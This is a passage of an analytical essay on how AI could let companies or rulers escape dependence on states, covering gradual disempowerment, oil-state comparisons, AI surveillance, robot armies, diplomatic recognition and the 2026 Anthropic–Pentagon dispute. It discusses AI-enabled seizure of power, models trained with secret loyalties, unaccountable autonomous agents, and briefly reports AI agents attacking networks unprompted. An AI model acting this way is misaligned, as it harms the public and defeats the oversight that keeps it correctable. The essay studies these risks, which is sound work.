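Ignoring a government is riskier. In 2024 Elon Musk's social network X refused to obey orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block certain accounts. In August the court had X blocked nationwide. It also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another company Musk controlled, and threatened to fine people who used software to get around the ban. X gave in, and Brazilians regained access in October. The court won because it targeted money and customers in Brazil, but it had to threaten ordinary users to do so. Some critics thought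 this endangered the freedoms the court was supposed to protect.

Singh and Reuel think it is a mistake to treat states and technology companies only as opponents. Governments subsidise AI companies and protect them from competition law, and companies give governments surveillance systems and military technology. Maastricht University's *Digital constitutionalism reversed?* calls the belief that technology giants have more influence than states unsubstantiated. Many governments can still shut down internet access, and they often use private platforms to impose restrictions.

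Coroado's view seems most plausible for companies that still depend on ordinary property rights. These companies can win particular disputes, especially against small countries, but a company that ignores one government usually relies on others to protect its bank accounts, patents and headquarters. Her argument is weaker for a company whose machines could supply and defend themselves, since she was writing about firms that sold online services and advertising.

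### If nobody needs to seize anything

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without a coup, a takeover or a single dominant company. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have depended on people. They think the second reason may matter more.

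States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a selfish reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. If AI did most of their work, that income would go to the AI's owners, and governments would have to tax them instead.

This could change what a government has reason to pay for. Suppose taxes on ordinary people provide 80% of its revenue, and good schools would increase the amount collected from them by 10%. The schools would add 8% to total revenue, so if they cost 4% of revenue, they pay for themselves. If ordinary people later provide only 5% of revenue, the same schools add 0.5%, and a government that cares only about its budget will close them. Voters could still insist on keeping the schools, but the schools would depend entirely on voters' influence.

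This account doesn't require anyone to want power. A ministry uses AI because it is cheaper, and a company uses it because its competitors do. Countries that refuse to use it may fall behind. Parliament still meets, but it relies on AI to draft laws and explain them, and people outside parliament have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get basic necessities.

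Power might pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people, and then it would not be concentrated in Stead and Hobbs's sense. But the same process would make it much easier for an official or company owner to take control later, because fewer people could stop them. The state would not have to disappear. In the worst outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, it is more capable than ever and no longer answers to its citizens.

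An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues support this, as well as limits on what AI can own or decide, and AI "delegates" that argue for people's interests. But they warn that redistribution makes people depend on the state for income just when the state no longer depends on them. Redistribution solves the economic problem only if the political system keeps working.

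### The comparison with oil states

Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, offer a partial test because they too can manage without taxing their citizens much. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a state becomes less responsive when it needs its people less, but the research is more divided than this suggests.

The best-known evidence for a political "resource curse" comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross suggested three reasons: the government can keep taxes low and buy support, it can pay for stronger security forces, and people don't move into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise and make demands. AI could have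 all three effects, and the last might be stronger than with oil because AI would remove jobs that already exist.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the resource curse in 2011. They argued that comparing countries can be misleading, because a country with a weak government and little other industry may have become both undemocratic and dependent on oil for the same historical reasons. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. On average they found that it did not, and some of their results linked higher resource income to more democracy.

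Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and kept the money. After that, authoritarian governments with oil were less likely to become democratic. If they are right, the danger comes more from a government's direct control of the income than from having a valuable resource. That would be a problem for proposals to tax AI heavily and spend the proceeds, because they would give governments that kind of income if they succeeded.

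Other cases show that the result isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters when the government can pay for public services without taxing them. Strong institutions that predate the money therefore seem to offer some protection, though AI might weaken them too.

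Oil states also need people in ways that a highly automated state might not. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, they cut off most of the country's oil exports and helped bring down the Shah. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners without political rights do most of the work, yet citizens receive generous benefits. This suggests that a ruler may share wealth with citizens whose labour he hardly needs, but he also knows that those citizens could turn against him. Evidence from oil states can't show how a ruler would behave if his security forces were machines.

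### Living on capital instead of wages

Some critics accept that AI could end most paid work but doubt that this would leave people powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing, because people would still own assets that brought in a large income. Retired people already live this way. A government could also tax AI companies or give everyone shares in them.

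This reply shows more convincingly that *some* humans would keep their power than that most would. The essay acknowledges that only a small fraction of people might own the assets. About 7% of American tax returns include income from rent, according to a comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, and most of those filers could not live on it. If a few owners received nearly all the income from AI, humanity as a whole might remain in control while almost everyone lost influence.

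Even people who own capital may lose power. Kulveit and colleagues report an example from Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). The English landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs who invested in new industries. Similarly, most future growth could happen in companies that today's shareholders don't own.

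Owners might respect the property of people who had become economically useless, and protect each other's claims, because any of them could be the next to lose their property. Forethought considers a similar problem with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to join the original 51.

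Forethought doubts that this fear would always be enough. The 51 might share an ideology, use AI to make promises they could not break, or take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. Forethought says that within a single country, the government could stop a majority from breaking away. People who live on capital would therefore have to hope that the government was still willing to protect them, even though it no longer needed their work and might not need their votes.

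## Replacing officials, consent and recognition

A company that could defeat or outspend a government would not yet be governing anyone. Rulers have also needed an administration that can find people and carry out decisions, enough acceptance that most people obey without being forced, and recognition from other governments. Someone who builds power outside the state has to get these without inheriting them from it, and AI seems much better suited to supplying administration than recognition.

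### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with other groups. *Infrastructural power*, which Tilly's kings lacked, is the capacity to carry out decisions throughout a territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble reaching most of them. A modern democratic government can't kill its critics, but it can tax people's incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

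Combining the two gives four types of state, with examples that Mann says fit only roughly.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| Strong despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A leader who takes over a democracy gains the state's infrastructural power along with the office, and then has to remove the checks that keep despotic power weak. A company with a drone army would start with despotic power but without infrastructural power. It might be able to kill anyone it could find, but it would have no register of where people lived and no office to collect their taxes.

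In his history, Mann finds virtually no techniques that belong only to states, which suggests that a private group could acquire the ones it lacks. Officials in Mesopotamia used early writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. Simpler alphabets later spread writing to traders and village priests, whose power came to rival that of the empires. States were the first to use statistics, and large companies later adopted them. Software for taxing and policing people could spread in the same way.

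Mann thinks companies lack control of a territory from a centre. "General Motors does not rule the territory around Detroit", he writes. It rules the assembly of cars and some parts of the lives of its workers, shareholders and customers. He thinks such a company could keep watch on a state it had propped up, but could not do the state's job without reorganising itself. An AI company likewise has customers scattered across many countries. To govern a place, it would have to deal with everyone there, including people who buy nothing from it. AI could reduce the cost of the extra staff, but the company would by then have become something like a state.

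An army doesn't fill this gap. Mann points out that soldiers can control daily behaviour only near their bases and supply routes, though they can punish open defiance over a much larger area. Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982 and could have done so again, but in his view it could not provide a political future for the islands. Long-range drones extend the area in which a ruler can punish defiance, but to control daily life, the ruler also needs to know who people are and what they are doing.

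### What surveillance cost in people

Gathering that knowledge used to take a lot of labour. By 1988, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of about 16.5 million people, that is one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, and one employee or informer for every 59. At the same ratio, a country of 340 million would need about 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million informers.

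Stasi staff opened letters, listened to conversations and secretly searched flats, and they also had to file what they learned. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives* lists 111 kilometres of documents, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 indexes.

AI could do the reading and filing cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that each East German had produced 10,000 words of speech and messages a day, and that a language model could read a million words for 20 cents. Reading everything would cost 73 cents per person per year, or about $12 million for the whole country. Paying 91,000 employees $30,000 each would cost $2.7 billion. Even at ten times the price, the reading would cost a small fraction of the wage bill.

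The comparison overstates what AI could replace, because reading was only part of the job. Informers could go where there was no microphone and win a dissident's trust. Phones now collect much of what informers used to report, but a private ruler would need access to the phones or to the companies that run the networks. Arresting and intimidating people would still require officers, or robots able to replace them.

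Detailed files on its citizens did not save the East German government once it no longer had people ready to use force on its behalf. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and troops who had prepared to stop them let them pass. Eight weeks later, citizens in Erfurt became the first to occupy a Stasi building.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps a government prevent unrest. It uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with nearly three million government contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts with firms on the list.

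When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of this software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. It is therefore hard to tell whether the software works, because places with more unrest also buy more of it.

The researchers got around this problem by using the weather. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather affects whether people elsewhere come out too. A statistical procedure picked the combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest. The researchers then asked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. If *A* is the amount of AI the police have bought, in standard deviations above the average, the estimated effect of the weather on unrest is:

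0.92 − 0.23*A*

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the effect was 0.92. With one standard deviation more, it was a quarter lower, at 0.69. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, though cameras without the software did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest either. This last result counts against the possibility that well-run or technically advanced places simply have fewer protests.

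The main estimate is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the test and somewhat stronger after the researchers control for population. The police also chose how much AI to buy, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

A year after buying the software, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. This is some evidence that software can replace the labour the Stasi needed, but these departments were adding AI to a police force that already covered the whole country. The study can't show what the software would do for someone without a police force.

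The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Technology that one government pays for can reach buyers elsewhere, much as Mann describes writing spreading beyond the palace.

### The records behind the software

To identify a face on camera, software has to match it with a photograph of a known person. Governments have such photographs because they make people carry identity documents. One contract that Beraja and colleagues found, which police in Heilongjiang province signed in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people, close to the province's whole population.

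Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, they find features that make authoritarian uses easier, such as pooling administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment. They selected systems with enough public documentation in English, so the comparison is more useful for explaining how such systems work than for showing how common they are. One of the six is a network of number-plate readers made by an American company, Flock Safety. The company can own every camera, but a number plate can be traced to a person only because a government keeps a register of vehicles.

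Private companies have found partial substitutes for government records. Clearview AI, another American company, collected tens of billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces the ability to search them. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but the company, which has no office in the European Union, called the fine unenforceable. A search returns web pages where a face appears, which is often enough to name someone, but it can't identify people who have no photographs online.

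World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to give each person a unique digital identity. Kenya suspended it in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data. World did not depend on the state's records, but it needed the state's permission to scan people in public.

Registers also have a legal force that a copy lacks. An entry in a land register makes somebody an owner because courts, banks and neighbours treat it as decisive. A private ruler could quickly copy every entry, but he would still have to persuade or force people to accept his version. This helps explain why Islamic State wanted Mosul's offices and staff as well as its files.

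### Private rules and private courts

Online platforms have gone furthest in building institutions that people use instead of the state's. In *Cloud Empires* (2022), the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta argues that many platform founders hoped to free people from governments and ended up creating institutions that look like governments. Pierre Omidyar, who started the auction site eBay in 1995, expected buyers and sellers to keep each other honest by leaving ratings. Fraud grew as more strangers used the site, and eBay had to write rules, check identities and settle disputes.

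Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and its payment company PayPal, has said that they handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled about 90% of them without an employee. Buyers and sellers in different countries could get a decision in days, even when a lawsuit would have cost more than the goods were worth. Capable AI could extend this to disputes that need judgement, such as whether a builder did the work properly.

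Platforms also make rules that businesses must follow. In 2017 Apple began rejecting phone apps built from templates, which many restaurants and small shops used because they couldn't afford custom software. Andrew Gazdecki, whose company made such apps, campaigned against the rule, a member of Congress wrote to Apple, and Apple relaxed it. Lehdonvirta emphasises that the people who depend on a platform usually have no vote in how it is run, and in this case they needed help from an elected official.

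A platform's main punishment is exclusion. It can withhold a payment or close an account, which works on people who want to keep trading. It can't evict a tenant or imprison a thief who has already left with the money. Most platforms also rely heavily on the state, since they verify users through passports, bank accounts and phone numbers, and can sue or call the police when their own rules fail.

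Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs that Lehdonvirta also discusses, lacked that backing and had no force to protect it from criminals or the state. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, ran a kind of administration, with ratings and a system that held buyers' money until the goods arrived, and strangers traded successfully for more than two years. But when someone threatened to expose the site's users, Ulbricht could not go to the police. Prosecutors presented evidence that he tried to pay for the blackmailer's murder, though it seems nobody was killed. American agents arrested him and closed the market in 2013.

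An AI company with its own robots would not have this weakness, because the robots could evict the tenant and guard the company's servers. Of the things a ruler needs besides force and money, everyday administration is the one AI could most plausibly supply without a state, provided the ruler had a way to identify people and enough time to build the records.

### Why rulers have depended on opinion

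In his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume argued that rulers depend entirely on people's opinions, because the ruled outnumber them and are therefore always stronger. He thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor might rule unarmed subjects by force, but he had to lead his own guards through what they believed.

Hume meant the belief that government in general benefits people, or the belief that these particular rulers have a right to power. He did not think fear could replace both beliefs, because one man can hurt only the few people within his reach. Subjects fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, just as soldiers in a coup back the side they expect others to back.

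The political theorist Hannah Arendt developed a similar argument in *On Violence* (1970). She defined power as people's ability to act together, and violence as something that depends on instruments. The extreme case of power is everyone acting together against one person, and the extreme case of violence is one person with the right weapons holding out against everyone. She argued that a gun can make someone obey but can't create power, and that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The Leipzig march fits her account well, because those who had weapons were unwilling to use them.

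Arendt allowed for one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a button "destroy whomever he pleased". She was writing about the power to destroy people, which is different from the power to govern them. A ruler who wants taxes, inventions or well-taught children needs people to cooperate, and a machine can stop a crowd from gathering much more easily than it can make a teacher teach well. If machines also produced everything he wanted, he could do without most of that cooperation.

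### Whom a ruler with robots would still need

Automation weakens both parts of Hume's argument. Superior numbers matter less against someone who commands a million machines, and he doesn't have to persuade the machines to follow him, as he would soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum essay, suggests that states may need few resources to identify and kill dissenters, and that robots may follow orders human soldiers would balk at. Mass protests would then be fairly easy to ignore.

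Replies to the essay disagree about whether a ruler could use robots to hold occupied territory without popular support. One commenter argues that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate. He thinks no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people who live there. The reply is that a ruler who needs only the mine and the robots can do without a contented population. The outcome therefore depends largely on how much killing the ruler would accept, and also on how well he can identify insurgents, which most foreign armies have done poorly. The Chinese results suggest that surveillance would help him, though they show that unrest decreased, not that it ended.

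Another commenter expects dependence to shift to different people rather than disappear. If AI models determine the outcome of wars, a country would have to satisfy a few dozen or a few hundred leading figures in technology, who would in turn have to motivate several thousand or tens of thousands of exceptional engineers.

A ruler who depends on fewer people can buy their loyalty more cheaply. With $1 billion a year, he could give a million soldiers $1,000 each or 5,000 engineers $200,000 each. He could also watch the 5,000 engineers far more closely. But each engineer would be harder to replace than a soldier, and a few of them might be able to disable the whole force. The Roman emperors Hume wrote about had the same problem with their guards, who were few and well paid but sometimes murdered an emperor.

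The ruler would depend on employees, investors and officials until his machines were ready, as well as on his suppliers of chips and electricity. If AI systems eventually took over the engineers' work, he might need almost no one, but he would then depend on how the systems behaved.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks replacing officials with AI agents should worry autocrats. A regime can threaten a disloyal official with prison, but it can't punish an AI agent, which can copy itself or move to another country. It also can't appeal to the agent's honour or love of the nation. Veitch concludes that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

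However, a ruler may not need the human kind of loyalty. He needs machines that reliably do what he wants, and training could make them loyal to him alone without threats or speeches. Veitch's objection is stronger as a point about reliability. AI agents have already attacked real computer networks without anyone telling them to, and a ruler whose entire army might do something similar would have reason to keep some human soldiers. A developer could also have trained the systems to refuse illegal orders. That would restore something like the check Hume described, but it would depend on decisions a few people made during training, and whoever controlled later training could remove it.

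### What recognition by other states adds

A ruler with an efficient administration and an obedient population may still have no legal standing abroad. The political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg explained why that standing matters in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982). Several African countries barely qualified as states by Weber's definition, because their governments, including those of Chad and Zaire, had at times lost control of large parts of their territory. Yet hardly any African state had disappeared or lost land to a neighbour since independence.

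Jackson and Rosberg answered that these countries had *juridical statehood*, meaning that other states accepted them as the legal authorities in their territories whether or not they controlled those territories. African governments had agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they inherited from colonial rule, because most feared secession at home. Breakaway governments therefore got little foreign support. Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, had an army and an administration, but only five countries recognised it, and Nigeria defeated it in 1970.

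Recognition brings practical benefits that force can't easily replace:

- **Treaties and membership.** A recognised state can sign agreements on trade, air traffic and extradition, and can join the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund.
- **Money.** It can borrow from international lenders and control the country's reserves abroad. In 2019 Britain recognised Venezuela's opposition leader as interim president while Nicolás Maduro still ran the country. The Bank of England held about $1.9 billion of Venezuelan gold, and Maduro could not get it back.
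- **Immunity.** Foreign courts generally can't try a serving head of state. Manuel Noriega controlled Panama through its army in the 1980s but never held the presidency. After American troops captured him, courts in the United States denied him immunity, partly because their government had never recognised him as head of state.

Noriega's case suggests that an executive who ruled from behind a figurehead might have no protection once he left territory he controlled.

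### Somaliland's long wait

Somaliland shows how long a capable government can go without these benefits. It declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has since run its own army, currency and elections. JNS's *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* reports an estimated population of 6.2 million. No member of the United Nations recognised Somaliland for more than 34 years, until Israel did so on 26 December 2025.

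Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026. Israel's ambassador, the first any country has accredited to Somaliland, presented his credentials in Hargeisa that autumn. In November 2026, Israel was still the only UN member to recognise Somaliland, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026). Somalia, the African Union, the Arab League and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation have criticised the relationship. Most of the world, including the United States, still treats the territory as part of Somalia, according to JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world’s first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026).

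Somalia had no effective central government for about two decades after 1991, but it kept its seat at the United Nations. In December 2023 its creditors agreed to debt relief worth $4.5 billion. Somaliland, which had been much better governed for most of that time, could not borrow from the same creditors.

This favours taking over a recognised state. A state's seat, treaties and debts normally survive a change of government, so the leader of a successful coup has a claim to all of them. Someone who founds a new state starts without them, as Somaliland did in 1991. Other governments can still refuse to deal with the new ruler of an existing state. After the Taliban captured Afghanistan in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves, and no country formally recognised the Taliban as the government until Russia did in July 2025. But nobody disputed that Afghanistan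 was a state, and the Taliban waited four years for recognition, compared with 34 for Somaliland.

A company with its own force and administration might therefore want to take over a weak state mainly for its legal position. It would replace the army and ministries with its own machines and keep the flag, the UN seat and a compliant president, much as the East India Company kept a nawab on the throne in Bengal. If Jackson and Rosberg are right, other governments might accept this more readily than a new country with the same rulers.

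A founder with something valuable to offer might also find a sponsor. Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, from which the Houthis have attacked Israel, and its president expects security cooperation with Israel to begin by the end of 2026. Somalia's president says Israel wants a naval base in Somaliland, although Somaliland's president said recently that no talks on one had taken place. A company with the world's best AI would have more to offer than Somaliland does. It could also do without recognition if it made its own chips, held no money abroad and could deter every foreign army, but such a company would already have overcome most of its dependence on states.

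### Power that does not come from law

Veitch argues more broadly that the power of AI will not need legal authority at all. In a first stage, which he calls "venture legalism", companies use contracts, corporate rights and legal loopholes to collect data and attract investment. Their systems then begin to act in ways that the law can't classify as legal or illegal, which Veitch calls *a-legality*. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books without permission, but he argues that this question makes no sense for an autonomous AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person and a penalty means nothing to it.

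Veitch's most concrete example is AI agents that run on blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single company controls. Such an agent could hold money and pay for its own computing, which some researchers call "machine sovereignty". He also points to governments' growing reliance on private software. In 2021, a senior executive at the data company Palantir said it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". On this view, the state may keep its offices and its recognition while more and more decisions come from systems that are not accountable to it.

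Courts have long made owners pay for the damage their horses do, and they can treat an AI system the same way if they can find whoever owns or uses it. The American judge who called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" did so. Veitch compares applying law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but an owner can be liable whether or not the horse understands the law. Even an agent on a blockchain runs on computers in some country's territory, and the police can unplug those they find. That becomes harder if the agent runs in many countries at once, or if shutting it down would also stop essential services.

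If an AI system is unaccountable because nobody controls it, its owner doesn't control it either. Such a system might weaken governments everywhere, but it would not put its owner in charge. To rule through AI, an owner would need systems that obey him, and then a court or a rival government would know whom to pursue.

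## What governments and AI companies can do to each other in 2026

An AI company has offices, bank accounts and data centres that governments can reach, and it sells products that some of those governments rely on. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tested how much each side could demand of the other.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

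American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

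In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

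Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work. He might instead force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

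Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban covered Amazon and Google, which supply the military and rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

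Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

| Government measure | What the courts have done |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | A California court blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

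Lin, the California judge, had suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later abandoned that claim. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier.

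The Washington court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute that the 2010 law requires a hostile motive, but found that the 2018 law does not. The possibility that Claude might refuse to work when the military needed it was enough. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

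The two courts described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin emphasised that the company can't alter or shut down a model once it has handed it over. The Washington majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply changed versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a developer may lose all access to a model on delivery but have already decided in training what the model will refuse to do. A secret loyalty instilled in training would also remain after the developer lost access.

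On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation still stands, and in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

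### How much the government gained

Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures under review there would cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect. It listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, even though the other designation was in force. Michael said on television the next day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

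Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's products. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using it. On 1 December Anthropic announced that approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that organisations in an earlier trial found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations fixed.

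The government punished Anthropic but did not make it supply Claude on the terms the military wanted. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, perhaps because it had alternatives to Claude. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems.

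In July OpenAI announced that its defence contracts had limits similar to Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal were "safety theater", though his rival had just won business from his own customer. If the Pentagon did accept OpenAI's limits, it can't have objected to Anthropic only because Anthropic's contract had limits. It may have cared more about who would interpret the limits, or about Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin concluded.

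### Electricity, exports and regulators

Governments can also pressure AI companies that aren't their suppliers. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, which slows expansion but leaves existing computers running. A 2025 Texas law also requires large new electricity users to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts and does not let officials cut off a company for other reasons, but the equipment to do so will already be in place.

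The American government can restrict exports of both chips and models. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling China a chip made for that market, then agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. According to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Officials could therefore restrict a company's newest products at short notice, either to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign governments or to punish a company they disliked.

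Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company without European staff or assets might refuse to pay, as Clearview AI has done, but any company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a strong reason to comply.

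The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as an official confirmed to Reuters in September. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, and the company called the suit unfair. These cases may take years, and AI companies have many ways to influence their regulators.

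Other measures depend on the companies' consent. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing of advanced models, run by the NSA. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic signed it four days after losing to the administration in court. No court can enforce the accord, so it would do little to restrain an executive who wanted to seize power. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it would support mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits.

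### What governments need from a few companies

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

These figures are less precise than they look. Nvidia's share of sales could be larger than its share of computing power if its chips cost more for the same performance. Estimates of computing capacity are rough because companies don't publish full lists of their chips, and the company that owns a data centre often rents it to another that decides what to run there. Stead and Hobbs's 90% figure for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is close to a well-known estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, which put Taiwan's share of the most advanced manufacturing capacity at 92% in 2019,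 but TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

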